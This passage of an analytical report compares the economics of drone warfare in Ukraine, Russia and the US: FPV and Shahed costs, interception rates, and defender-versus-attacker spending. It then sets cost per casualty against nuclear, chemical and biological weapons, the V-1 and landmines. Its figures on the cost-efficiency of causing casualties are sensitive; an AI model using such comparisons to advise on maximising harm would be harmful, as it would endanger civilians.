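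American drones cost more partly because the law bars the Pentagon from buying drones with certain Chinese components, so manufacturers must use other suppliers, which are often smaller and more expensive. Wages are also higher. The size of the orders probably matters as much. An order of 30,000 drones split among 12 companies averages 2,500 each, a twentieth of what the average Ukrainian maker can build in a year. The programme is designed with this in mind, so that by the end fewer companies would share a larger order, with 30,000 drones each.

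In June 2025 Britain planned to supply Ukraine with 100,000 drones by April 2026 as part of a £350 million ($474 million) investment, according to Janes. The average is about $4,700 per drone. Many were FPV drones, but the total also covers other types and perhaps equipment and support, so the average overstates the price of a British FPV.

| Purchase | Price per drone | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
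| Ukrainian FPV drones, 2025 | $200 to $1,000 | average range, from CSIS |
| British drones for Ukraine, 2025–26 | about $4,700 | whole budget divided by the number of drones, several types |
| Drone Dominance, first phase | $5,000 | planned price |
| Drone Dominance, last phase | $2,300 | planned price |

Even the last American target price is more than twice the top of the Ukrainian price range. A more expensive drone could still be the better purchase if it hits more often, and an American model may have better cameras or radios.

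China's role is harder to measure because most of its strength is in parts, which a count of finished drones misses. TechRadar reports the usual estimate of China's output as about 2 million drones a year, most of them simple civilian models. If so, China makes fewer complete drones than Ukraine. But at four motors for each quadcopter, Ukraine's 8 million and Russia's 7.3 million FPV drones would need about 61 million motors a year, and Chinese factories probably already supply a large share of these, directly or through resellers.

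If China decided to build FPV drones for its own army, it would therefore already have the parts industry that its rivals are trying to create. It could probably increase production faster than the United States and perhaps faster than Ukraine did, although nobody outside China has published a reliable estimate of how many it could make. China has a much larger population than Russia or Ukraine, so it has less need to reduce the number of pilots it uses. But it has still shown an interest in autonomy, and it displayed AI-powered drones at its military parade in September 2025.

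## The Shahed and its copies, and what it costs to stop them

FPV drones mostly hit targets near the front. Russia relies heavily on a larger one-way attack drone, the Iranian Shahed-136, to attack power stations and cities hundreds of kilometres away, and now builds it under the name Geran-2. The United States has also copied it, as the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS). These drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, far more than an FPV drone but far less than many of the missiles that air defences fire at them.

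The Shahed-136 is 3.5 metres long and weighs about 200 kilograms. It flies at about 185 km/h, so a flight of 1,000 kilometres takes more than five hours. Most published estimates of its range fall between 970 and 2,500 kilometres, although one Russian version carries less fuel and reaches only about 650.

SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, based LUCAS largely on a captured Shahed. LUCAS is slightly smaller than the original and has a range of about 800 kilometres. The US military announced in December 2025 that it had sent a squadron of the drones to the Middle East. Iran used the Shahed in its 2026 war with the United States, and American forces used LUCAS against Iran that February, the drone's first officially confirmed use in combat.

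Ukraine also builds long-range drones, some modelled on the Shahed. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) put Ukraine's output in August at about 300 a day.

### Most fly to a fixed point

The crew usually gives a Shahed the coordinates of a target before launch. The drone navigates there with satellite signals and motion sensors, then dives at that point regardless of what is there. Because a person chose the target, a Shahed of this type is not an autonomous weapon system, even though it navigates and attacks by itself. The US military says LUCAS can operate autonomously, which may mean only that it flies without a pilot.

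Some Russian versions also carry cameras and AI hardware. According to Frontliner, the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera, an AI module and a radio control system was on 19 June 2025. That month Ukrainian military intelligence reportedly examined a Geran-2 with an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson computer, from the same family as the Molniya's computer. The Geran-2's computer could reportedly find targets by itself, but the drone could also transmit video, so a person may have been watching and choosing the targets.

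A hit on a moving target doesn't prove that a drone is autonomous either, because an operator may be steering it. In late January 2026 three Gerans hit a moving passenger train near Kharkiv, and reports attributed the attack to operators steering the drones through Starlink, the satellite internet service. Frontliner says that the newer Geran-4 detects and strikes targets on its own. As with the V2U, that could mean anything from terminal guidance to choosing its own targets.

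### From Iranian imports to a Russian factory

McAuliffe recounts that Russia could not build one-way attack drones in large numbers at first and turned to Iran for help. In November 2022 the two countries agreed that Russia would make the Shahed itself, with Iran supplying key components. By July 2023 the British group Conflict Armament Research had examined the remains of two drones and concluded that they were a new, Russian-made variant.

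The Russian factory in the Alabuga economic zone in Tatarstan was supposed to build 6,000 drones by summer 2025. By late spring of that year it had reportedly built about 26,000 and was making around 170 a day, or 5,100 a month. Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia planned to build 40,000 Geran-2s in 2025, a lower rate of about 3,300 a month, along with 24,000 Gerberas, cheaper drones that often serve as decoys.

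These estimates may be closer than they look. The planned Gerans and Gerberas together come to 64,000 a year, or about 175 a day, so the figure of 170 a day may include both. The number of launches is consistent with that. Russia launched 5,312 drones "of various types" in October 2025, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Air defense effectiveness is declining* (2025), and production of 170 a day would come to 5,270 that month. If the figure does include both, Russia was launching its long-range drones about as fast as it built them.

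Estimates of the price vary even more.

| Price | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $193,000 | export price of an Iranian Shahed-136 |
| $10,000 to $50,000 | estimates of what a Shahed costs to produce domestically |
| $30,000, rising to about $80,000 | a 2024 estimate of the Geran-2's production cost before and after Russian upgrades |
| $100,000 | a Shahed in late 2026, according to UNITED24 Media |
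| $35,000 | build cost of LUCAS |

An export price includes the seller's profit, and Iran's customer, Russia, had few alternatives. Estimates of production cost leave out that profit, and some may also leave out the cost of the factory. Russia has also upgraded the drone's electronics and now flies jet-powered versions as well. LUCAS is a useful check because an American firm, paying American wages, can apparently build a similar, slightly smaller drone for $35,000. A basic Geran-2 therefore probably costs Russia much less than $193,000, but an upgraded one could easily cost twice as much as LUCAS.

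### How many get through

Ukraine shot down about 220 Shaheds in September and October 2022 combined, the first two months in which Russia used them widely. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* contrasts this with October 2026, when Ukraine destroyed more than 8,000 drones and missiles. In the years between, Russia launched 243 Shaheds and 24 missiles in one October, apparently that of 2023 (Ukrainian News Agency, *Russians launch 243 Shaheds and 24 missiles over Ukraine in October*), and used more than 2,000 Shaheds in October 2024, according to the President of Ukraine (2024).

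| October | Launched | Stopped | Share stopped | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 243 | 228 | 94% | Shaheds |
| 2024 | more than 2,000 | no figure | no figure | Shaheds |
| 2025 | 5,312 | 4,242 | 80% | drones of various types |
| 2026 | no figure | more than 8,000 | no figure | drones and missiles |

Between October 2023 and October 2025, the share of drones that Ukraine stopped fell by only 14 percentage points, but the number it failed to stop rose from 15 to 1,070. If Ukraine had still stopped 94 percent, about 330 would have got through, so more launches alone explain less than a third of the increase. The rest came from the drop in the share stopped, since 14 points amounts to hundreds of drones when Russia launches thousands. The comparison is rough because the 2025 total probably includes many decoys.

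Totals from different announcements don't always match. For October 2025, Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces destroy 11,269 air targets during October* (2025) gives a much higher number than the 4,242 in the table. It includes 591 reconnaissance drones and 7,930 drones of "other types", many of them probably small drones near the front. Only 2,416 were Shahed-type attack drones. It isn't safe to compare the 8,000 of October 2026 with either total, because Ukraine would seem to have stopped nearly twice as many as the 4,242 but fewer than the 11,269.

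All these counts come from Ukrainian authorities, who have reason to present their defences favourably. But they also published the 2025 decline, from over 90 percent early in the year to about 80 percent in October, which makes the figures more believable. A better check would start from damage on the ground. Вельш's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol X* draws on a database of recorded air strikes on civilian targets since autumn 2022. Janes reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in 2026 that interception of one-way attack drones had improved.

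Even when air defences stop most of an attack, dozens of drones and missiles can get through. On 10 October 2025 Russia launched 465 drones and 32 missiles at Ukraine. By Ukraine's preliminary count, its defences stopped 420 of the 497, or 85 percent. Interfax-Ukraine reported that 60 drones and 13 missiles hit 19 locations, an average of almost four per location, and that debris fell on seven other locations.

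### Interceptor drones and the person who picks the target

Ukraine's defences against drones include electronic jamming, guns, helicopters, fighter aircraft and surface-to-air missiles. General Syrskyi said in September 2025 that helicopters accounted for about 40 percent of drone kills. Defenders around Kyiv have also installed more than a dozen automated heavy machine gun turrets, according to UNITED24 Media's *Kyiv Rolls Out 12+ .50-Cal Turrets to Hunt Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones*.

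The newest kind is the interceptor drone, a small, fast drone that destroys other drones in the air. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones start autonomous Russian Shahed interceptions* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of about 1,500 Russian drones shot down this way. That is a small total, since Ukraine stopped about as many drones every 11 days in October 2025, but interceptors can account for a large share of the drones shot down in one area. The 7th Air Assault Corps' *50% More Shahed Drones Shot Down in the Corps’ Area of Responsibility* (2025) reports 10 Shaheds downed in August and 16 in September as of late that month, 9 of the 16 by interceptor drones. The corps' other weapons downed the remaining 7, fewer than the August total, so the interceptors may have hit some drones that the older weapons would otherwise have shot down, as well as some that would have got through.

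Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 reaches 500 to 600 km/h, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). Faster drones can cut the time mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola's *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (2026). That interceptor, the STING S, had shot down its first jet-powered drones by the time of that report. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests Four Interceptors to Counter Jet-Powered Geran Drones* (2026) shows that Ukraine was testing four designs at once.

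With so little time, there is a strong case for automating interception. In spring 2026, Ukraine tested a system in the Kharkiv region that its developer, MaXon Systems, says automates 95 percent of the process from launch to kill. The interceptor works with Ukraine's radar network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*.

A person still chooses what the MaXon interceptor attacks. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains that the operator follows the tracks of incoming aircraft, selects one and orders the attack. The drone then flies to the target, recognises it and destroys it. The 95 percent is the share of the work that the machine does, and the remaining 5 percent includes choosing the target. DroneHunter, the American net-throwing drone, has a similar arrangement. People would also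 verify targets in ALITA, a system that Ukraine is planning.

Another interceptor, LITAVR, shows how loosely people use the word "autonomous". In July 2026 РБК-Україна called it the world's first fully autonomous interceptor of its type. A month earlier, *Defense Ministry speaks about Ukrainian LITAVR interceptor drone with homing system* had described a pilot who could be thousands of kilometres away and could make the drone safe and bring it back if it found no target.

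Mistakes by an interceptor should be less dangerous than mistakes in an attack on the ground, because nobody is aboard a Shahed. But Ukrainian helicopters hunt Shaheds too, and an interceptor that attacked a helicopter by mistake could kill its crew. An operator who has just checked the radar tracks may be able to prevent that, though this would delay the attack by a second or two.

### What it costs to stop one drone

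The usual example of a defender spending far more than the attacker is a Patriot battery firing at a Shahed. UNITED24 Media prices the battery's PAC-3 missile at $5 million and the drone at $100,000, so the defender spends $50 for every dollar the drone costs. If the drone costs $35,000, the defender spends $143 per dollar.

RBC-Ukraine says that interceptor drones are several times cheaper than air-defence missiles. This alone doesn't make them cheaper than their targets, because a fifth of $5 million is still $1 million. Suppose, for illustration, that an interceptor costs $5,000, the price the Pentagon planned to pay for small attack drones in the first phase of Drone Dominance, and that 65 percent of interceptors destroy their targets. Each kill then costs

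$5,000 ÷ 0.65 ≈ $7,700.

Shooting down a $35,000 drone costs the defender less than the drone's price if each interceptor costs less than $22,750, or 65 percent of that price. For a Gerbera, which costs about $10,000, the limit is about $6,500. A lower success rate would reduce both limits.

Ammunition for guns is also cheap. If a heavy machine-gun round costs $5 and a crew fires 1,000 rounds for each drone it destroys, each kill costs $5,000 in ammunition. Both numbers are assumptions, but at $5 a round the crew would have to fire 7,000 rounds per kill before the ammunition cost as much as a $35,000 drone.

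| Defence | Cost per drone stopped | Spent per $1 of a $35,000 drone | Spent per $1 of a $100,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3, if every missile hits | $5 million | $143 | $50 |
| $5,000 interceptor, 65% success | $7,700 | $0.22 | $0.08 |
| Gunfire, 1,000 rounds at $5 | $5,000 | $0.14 | $0.05 |

The table covers only what the defender uses up. A gun protects a small area, so a large country needs many guns and crews, most of which will have nothing to shoot at on a given night. Interceptors also need radars and trained operators. Ukraine's air force flew 551 sorties in October 2025, about 340 of them to provide fighter cover. The full cost of gunfire and interceptors is therefore well above the table's figures, but probably still far below $5 million per kill.

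Defenders can also combine weapons. If a battery fires a PAC-3 only when a $5,000 interceptor has failed, the average cost per drone falls from $5 million to about $1.76 million, since 35 percent of drones still need the missile. If there is time to try a second interceptor with the same 65 percent chance of success, the average falls to about $620,000. Missiles still account for nearly all of that, so the defender gains much more from a higher success rate than from a cheaper interceptor. The jet-powered Alexa Spatium interceptor can return to its launch site if it doesn't complete its mission, according to *Defence Forces arsenal expands* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026), so some failed flights would cost little more than fuel.

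### Why the cheaper side can still lose

The attacker's cost also depends on the interception rate. If each drone costs $35,000 and Ukraine stops 90 percent of them, Russia spends $350,000 for each one that gets through. If Ukraine stops only 80 percent, twice as many get through, and Russia spends $175,000 for each.

The damage a drone would do matters more than its price when deciding whether to fire a missile at it. On the night of 10 October, almost everything that Ukraine did not stop hit something. When so few drones miss, a $5 million missile is worth firing if the drone would otherwise do more than about $5 million of damage. That would justify protecting $50 million of equipment at a power station, but not a $200,000 warehouse. If the drone is heading for a block of flats, a government will probably fire whatever it has.

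October 2025 shows how a defender can spend less on interceptors than the attacker spends on drones and still lose more overall. At $35,000 each, Russia's 5,312 drones would have cost $186 million. Ukraine stopped 4,242 of them. If it had used interceptors for all of those, at $7,700 per kill, it would have spent about $33 million, less than a fifth as much as Russia. The other 1,070 drones got through. If they did more than $143,000 of damage each on average, Ukraine's total losses were greater than Russia's spending. The real sums are different, because jamming stopped some of the drones without using up an interceptor, and decoys cost less than Gerans and do less damage.

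The supply of interceptors matters as well as their cost. A PAC-3 fired at a Shahed cannot be used against a ballistic missile, which an interceptor drone is far too slow to catch. Ukraine stopped only 54 percent of Russian missiles in October 2025. Having a larger budget than the attacker does not help a battery that has run out of missiles, and Ukraine gets many of its missiles from allies, who may not be able to replace them quickly.

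The United States seems to have copied the Shahed because it faced the same problem. An American official told CNN in December 2025 that relying on larger, more expensive precision weapons had "put our forces at a disadvantage". With LUCAS, its copy of the Shahed, the United States can also make Iran spend money to stop cheap drones. How much Iran loses depends on the cost of what it fires at the drones and the value of what they would have hit.

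## What nuclear, chemical and biological weapons cost beside drones

Drones are far cheaper to start making than nuclear weapons. The United States spent tens of billions of dollars in today's money before it had its first atomic bomb, while a small firm can start making FPV drones with bought-in parts and little machinery. Drones have a less clear advantage on the other two measures, the price of one more weapon and the cost per hit. One hit may kill a single soldier or much of a city's population, so the comparison has to use cost per casualty (a person killed or injured) instead of cost per hit, or cost per death where the records count only the dead.

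Old sums also need converting to 2026 dollars, which means multiplying them by the rise in American consumer prices since the money was spent. The multiplier is about 20 for 1942, 19 for 1944, 9 for 1969, 2.2 for 1995 and 2.1 for 1996.

### The first atomic bombs and the later ones

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $36 to $45 billion in today's dollars, depending on the price index used. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, which comes to about $36 billion when multiplied by 19 to adjust for consumer prices. Brookings itself used an index that rose faster than consumer prices and got $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, or about $45 billion today. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) used an index based on production-line workers' pay and got $30 billion in 2012 dollars, or roughly $43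 billion today.

The Manhattan Project spent only 4 percent of its money on the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, and 84 percent on Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. By August 1945 it had produced four devices, at an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, or $10.5 billion in today's dollars. A fifth device would have cost far less than that average because the plants already existed.

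The total also leaves out most of the cost of delivery. Brookings excludes the $76 million the air force spent modifying 46 B-29 bombers and training their crews. Designing and building the B-29 fleet cost about $3 billion at the time, more than the bomb.

Estimates of the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945 run from about 110,000 to 210,000. Dividing the cost of the whole project by these gives

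$36 billion ÷ 210,000 ≈ $170,000 per death; $45 billion ÷ 110,000 ≈ $410,000 per death.

Later warheads were much cheaper. Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* puts US spending on nuclear weapons up to 1996 at $5,481 billion in 1996 dollars, of which only about $409 billion went to developing and building the warheads. The country made roughly 70,000 warheads, at an average of about $5.8 million each, or $12 million in 2026 dollars. With the bombers, missiles, submarines, command systems and everything else included, the average is about $164 million in 2026 dollars.

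The Nagasaki bomb killed between 40,000 and 70,000 people. If the bomb alone cost $12 million, that would be $170 to $300 per death. If it cost $164 million, it would be $2,300 to $4,100. The cost per death of a nuclear weapon can vary by a factor of more than a thousand, depending on whether we count the programme, the full system or just one more warhead.

### Chemical weapons, from a state budget to Aum Shinrikyo

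The budget of the US Chemical Warfare Service rose from $2 million in 1940 to over $1 billion in 1942, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The 1942 budget is more than $20 billion in today's money. The country spent less than that on poison gas that year, because the service also supplied incendiary bombs, smoke and gas masks. American forces did not use gas in battle during the Second World War, so we can't calculate a cost per casualty.

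Gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, of whom around 90,000 died. The death rate was low partly because soldiers soon had masks. No government left accounts that would let us calculate what the attacks cost per casualty.

The best-documented non-state case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Stern, in *Weapons of Mass Impact*, counted eleven dead and over 600 hospitalized. Later counts put the Tokyo deaths at 13 or 14, with thousands of others seeking medical help. The group had also killed eight people in an attack in Matsumoto the year before. The usual estimate is that it spent $30 million on chemical weapons, or $66 million in today's money. Using the higher Tokyo count, the two attacks killed 22 people, which works out to $3 million per death in today's money.

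Aum spent a lot for so few deaths because it paid for a factory that it hardly got to use before the police closed in. It had money, trained chemists and years of relative freedom, and it still killed far fewer people than it intended. Nobody could have predicted that from a list of costs, because the weapon was difficult to make and use.

### Biological weapons, with large programmes and little recorded use

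*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) lists offensive biological programmes in 11 states during the twentieth century, but only 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000. Japan's attacks in China were by far the deadliest. Historians' estimates of the death toll range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. There is no reliable figure for what Japan spent.

The American programme is easier to price. It began in 1943 at Camp Detrick in Maryland, where some 4,000 people worked, and President Nixon ended it in 1969. The usual figure for its total cost is about $700 million in the money of the time. Its value today depends on when the money was spent, and most of the annual budgets are hard to establish. It would be about $6 billion if all the money had been spent at the end and about $13 billion if all had been spent at the start. The Soviet Union, China and North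 Korea accused the United States of using biological weapons in the Korean War, but *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* notes that nobody has proved it. Because no use has been confirmed, a cost per casualty again can't be calculated.

In 1979 anthrax accidentally escaped from a Soviet weapons facility and killed 66 people, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat*.

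Defence can cost a great deal even when very few people die. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001 and made 17 others ill. Over roughly the next ten years, the government appropriated about $64 billion for protection against biological weapons. A biological attack can look very cheap to the attacker when compared with what the defender spends, as with a Shahed and a Patriot missile. We can't count the whole $64 billion as damage from the letters, though, because the government was preparing for much worse attacks.

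### The V-1, a cheap pilotless weapon of 1944

The Shahed's closest historical predecessor is Germany's V-1 flying bomb, a small pilotless jet aircraft with an explosive warhead. Crews launched it towards a city, and an onboard counter made it dive after a set distance. Because people chose the target, the V-1 was not an autonomous weapon system, and neither is a Shahed with fixed coordinates.

A V-1 cost about 5,000 Reichsmarks. That is $2,000 at the pre-war official rate of 2.5 to the dollar, or about $38,000 in 2026 dollars. The American LUCAS costs $35,000 to build, so this kind of weapon costs about as much now as it did 80 years ago. But the German price is misleadingly low, because some of the factories used forced labour.

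Germany launched about 10,000 V-1s at Britain. Roughly a quarter reached London, and British fighters, guns and balloons destroyed about 4,000. The V-1s killed 6,184 people in Britain and injured 17,981.

10,000 × $38,000 = $380 million; $380 million ÷ 24,165 ≈ $16,000 per casualty.

Germany's V-1s cost about $61,000 per death. This figure leaves out development, factories and launch sites, for which there is no reliable separate total. It also leaves out the many V-1s fired at Belgium.

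### Landmines, which are cheaper still

An antipersonnel mine is cheaper than any drone. In the 1990s, the UN usually put the price of a mine at $3 to $30 and the cost of removing one at $300 to $1,000. The purchase price is about $7 to $66 in 2026 dollars. A mine needs no pilot, battery or radio link, and it can still kill someone decades after it was laid. *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* notes that mines and unexploded munitions have contaminated land in many wars.

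The cost per casualty of land mines is very uncertain, because armies often kept poor records of the mines they laid. Common estimates in the 1990s were 100 million mines in the ground and about 25,000 people killed or injured each year. Over 20 years, that rate would have produced 500,000 casualties. The mines would have cost $660 million to $6.6 billion, or $1,300 to $13,000 per casualty. Later estimates of the number of mines were much lower, which would reduce the cost per casualty in proportion.

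Casualties have since fallen a long way, helped by mine clearance and the treaty against antipersonnel mines. The Landmine Monitor still recorded 5,757 casualties from mines and explosive remnants of war in 2023, including at least 1,983 deaths. Civilians made up 84 percent of the casualties whose status was known. Some of the deaths happened in places where fighting had ended long before.

### What drones cost per casualty in Ukraine

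Ukraine received 3 million FPV drones in 2025. At $200 to $1,000 each, they cost between $600 million and $3 billion.

Ukrainian and Western estimates put Russian losses that year at a little over 400,000 soldiers killed or wounded. Ukrainian officials attribute 70 to 80 percent of battlefield losses to drones. The New York Times also found that drones caused most of the wounds, which could mean any share above half. If drones caused 50 to 80 percent of the 400,000 losses, they killed or wounded 200,000 to 320,000 soldiers.

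| Assumptions | Spending | Casualties | Cost per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap drones, 80% of losses | $600 million | 320,000 | $1,900 |
| $500 drones, 65% of losses | $1.5 billion | 260,000 | $5,800 |
| Expensive drones, 50% of losses | $3 billion | 200,000 | $15,000 |
| All kinds of drone, 50% of losses | $15 billion | 200,000 | $75,000 |

The last row is a rough upper estimate. FPV drones did not cause all these casualties. Larger drones also killed soldiers with bombs, and reconnaissance drones found many of the targets. Ukraine's purchasing agency signed drone contracts worth about $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026, so $15 billion is a year's spending at that rate. That figure is too high for 2025, when Ukraine bought fewer drones, and it includes long-range models that rarely attack soldiers.

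The middle row fits the known hit rates. If 15 percent of 3 million drones hit something, there were 450,000 hits, or just over 1.5 per casualty. That is plausible, because many drones hit empty vehicles, bunkers or equipment. But the casualty estimates are the weakest part of the calculation. If Ukraine and its allies have overstated Russian losses by a factor of two, every cost in the table doubles.

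Pilots flew nearly all of these drones. If $70 guidance modules raised the hit rate of $500 drones from 15 to 75 percent, and each hit harmed as many people as before, the middle figure would fall from $5,800 to about $1,300, including the modules ($5,800 × 570/500 ÷ 5). Both conditions are doubtful, because the 75 percent figure comes from makers and users, and Russian soldiers would change how they move.

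For civilians the calculation comes out very differently. UN human rights monitors recorded 577 civilians killed and 3,288 injured by short-range drones in 2025, compared with 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024. Most were in territory that Ukraine controls. If Russia built 4 million FPV drones that year at Ukrainian prices, it spent $800 million to $4 billion:

$800 million ÷ 3,865 ≈ $210,000 per casualty; $4 billion ÷ 3,865 ≈ $1.03 million per casualty.

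The cost per civilian harmed includes all of these drones, though Russia used most of them against soldiers and equipment, so it doesn't show that drones are an expensive way to harm civilians. Nobody has published the number of drones that pilots flew at civilians. The UN count is also a minimum, because its monitors include only cases they can verify and have little access to occupied areas. It also leaves out harm from Shaheds, because the monitors count long-range drones together with missiles.

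### The weapons compared

| Weapon and record | Cost of starting | One more weapon | People harmed | Cost per person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1945 | $36–45 billion | $12 million for an average later US warhead | 110,000–210,000 killed | $170,000–410,000 per death, whole programme |
| US Chemical Warfare Service | over $20 billion in 1942 alone | no figure | no use in battle | none |
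| Aum Shinrikyo | $66 million | no figure | about 22 killed | $3 million per death |
| US biological programme, 1943–69 | $6–13 billion | no figure | no confirmed use | none |
| V-1 against Britain | no reliable figure | $38,000 | 6,184 killed, 17,981 injured | $16,000 per casualty, weapons only |
| Antipersonnel mines | low | $7–66 | about 25,000 casualties a year in the 1990s | $1,300–13,000 per casualty over 20 years |
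| FPV drones, Russian soldiers, 2025 | low | $200–1,000 | 200,000–320,000 casualties | $1,900–15,000 per casualty, drones only |
| FPV drones, civilians, 2025 | low | $200–1,000 | 577 killed, 3,288 injured | $210,000–1.03 million per casualty, drones only |

The rows with the lowest costs per casualty all exclude startup costs, and they count the injured as well as the dead. If a quarter to half of the Russian casualties died, drones cost $3,800 to $60,000 per death. That range is still well below the figure for the Manhattan Project and overlaps with the one for a full nuclear system. It is above the $170 to $300 per death that the Nagasaki bomb would have cost at the price of a later warhead.

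Drones are not the cheapest weapon per death for a state that has nuclear weapons, but they offer a low cost per casualty without a huge initial investment. At $5,800 per casualty, the $45 billion spent on the Manhattan Project would pay for drone attacks causing about 7.8 million casualties, many times more than either drones or nuclear weapons have caused. Landmines had already made cheap killing possible without that investment, but they only harm people who come to them.

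### What cost per casualty leaves out

A single aircraft dropped the atomic bomb that killed tens of thousands of people in Hiroshima in one morning. Ukraine needed a year, about 3 million drones and thousands of crews to cause casualties on a similar scale. A slow weapon gives the other side time to adapt. Russian soldiers could spread out, jam the drones or put up nets, and their government could negotiate or stop the attack, but people in Hiroshima could do none of this after the bomb fell.

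A cost per casualty also can't be carried over between drone attacks on Russian soldiers and the bombing of Hiroshima, because the soldiers expected drones and had some protection from them, while most of the dead in Hiroshima were civilians who had no warning.

Governments buy nuclear weapons mainly to deter enemies, and cost per death doesn't measure how well a weapon does that. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, takes the danger from massed drones very seriously but expects nuclear weapons to remain the more reliable deterrent. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons, discussed the phrase "the poor man's atomic bomb" on the website Rorotoko. He argued that biological weapons may be cheaper than nuclear ones but can't deter an enemy in the same way. His 2015 article *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man’s Atomic Bomb*, reprinted by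 TRANSCEND Media Service, also rejects the idea.

The table also leaves out later harm. The figures for Hiroshima and Nagasaki stop at the end of 1945, before most of the cancers that radiation caused. Mines injure people for decades and keep farmers off their land. An unexploded FPV drone may also remain dangerous, though its battery soon runs down and it can no longer fly to a target.

### The 1969 figures on cost per square kilometre

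A much simpler comparison has circulated for decades. The usual version is that a group of experts told the UN in 1969 that causing civilian casualties would cost about $2,000 per square kilometre with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with nerve gas and $1 with biological weapons.

The Jewish Virtual Library's *Chemical Terrorism* takes the estimate from Joseph Douglass and Neil Livingstone, who cited it 18 years later in a 1987 book. Its text appears to come from Purver (1995), *Chemical and Biological Terrorism*, a review for Canada's intelligence service. *Chemical Terrorism* also notes that Douglass and Livingstone seem to contradict themselves, because earlier in the book they had called chemical weapons cheaper than biological ones.

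The UN published an expert report on chemical and biological weapons in 1969. Its discussion of production, delivery, protection and the cost to society gives no price per square kilometre, but it puts the cost of a plant for making and filling nerve-agent munitions at about $150 million, or $1.35 billion today. The experts considered chemical and biological weapons cheaper than nuclear ones. But they stressed that a country would have to pay for them in addition to its conventional weapons, since no army could rely on them alone, and that aircraft and other means of delivery would cost more than the weapons. They called comparisons of the effectiveness of different classes of weapon "hazardous and often futile".

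According to *Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind*, an N.Z. Press Association newspaper report from that July, the experts also put the investment over several years at $5 to $10 billion for nuclear weapons and $1 to $5 billion each for chemical and biological weapons. In 2026 dollars, that is $45 to $90 billion for nuclear weapons, which fits the recorded cost of the Manhattan Project, and $9 to $45 billion for each of the others. The experts concluded that chemical and biological weapons were not a cheap substitute for other weapons.

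If $1 per square kilometre is meant to cover a whole programme, it contradicts these investment figures. At that price, a biological programme costing $1 billion would have to affect a billion square kilometres, about twice the surface of the Earth. At most, $1 could be the price of a little more material for a state that already has laboratories, factories, aircraft and trained crews. The figures per square kilometre may still come from something an expert said in 1969, but without the calculation behind them they are useless for comparing weapons. They also measure cost by area, and a square kilometre may hold thousands of people or none.

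A later comparison has a similar weakness. ScienceBlog reports that a CIA analyst put the cost of developing a biological programme at about $10 million, a chemical one at $100 million and a nuclear one at $2 billion. The ranking is probably right, but the recorded American programmes cost far more, and ScienceBlog doesn't explain what size of programme the analyst had in mind. Aum spent about a third of the chemical figure and never had a state's capability.

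### Which ingredients outsiders can watch

The plants that produce nuclear material made the first atomic bombs expensive, and such plants also make nuclear programmes easier to detect. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large or specialised facilities and leaves material that inspectors can measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert this material from civilian reactors and plants. States have hidden nuclear work from the agency, but doing so meant concealing substantial activity.

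Chemical weapons are harder to monitor because ordinary industry uses many of the same ingredients. In *Preventing CBW*, an essay from the late 1960s, Humphrey and Meselson warned that factories for chemical and biological weapons might look much like those that make fine chemicals, antibiotics or vaccines. They expected inspection to be much more difficult than for nuclear material. States have since made inspection work to some extent for chemicals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, governments declare certain chemicals and let international inspectors visit plants.

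The treaty against biological weapons has no such inspections. The Soviet Union helped found it in the 1970s and then ran a large secret programme, which President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Compliance is hard to check, according to Koblentz, because the same equipment and knowledge can be used for medicine, defence or weapons. But the skills are still specialised, and governments can restrict access to the most dangerous organisms.

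Inspectors would have even less to look for with drones, because most of the parts are civilian goods that factories make by the million, and a firm can change the software in minutes. Even a visit to every drone workshop in Ukraine would teach them little. Military explosives are easier to control, but any state with an arms industry already has them.

Hundreds of thousands of drones are harder to hide than a few, because an army has to order them, store them and train crews. Other governments may see the build-up even if they can't count the drones, but they will find it much harder to tell how many can choose their own targets.

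## Whether massed autonomous drones are weapons of mass destruction

People who want to class drones as weapons of mass destruction mean thousands of drones attacking together, with software choosing the targets. They accept that one drone does little harm. Massed drones would meet the UN's definition if the harm they did were comparable to that of the weapons it lists.

### Russell's argument from scale

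Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known case for treating massed autonomous drones as weapons of mass destruction. In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) called a weapon scalable if its user can increase its impact just by having more of it. Rifles are not scalable in this sense, because a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and supporting that many soldiers takes almost a whole state. A million autonomous weapons would need "just a few people to acquire and program them", so a buyer could increase the harm just by spending more money.

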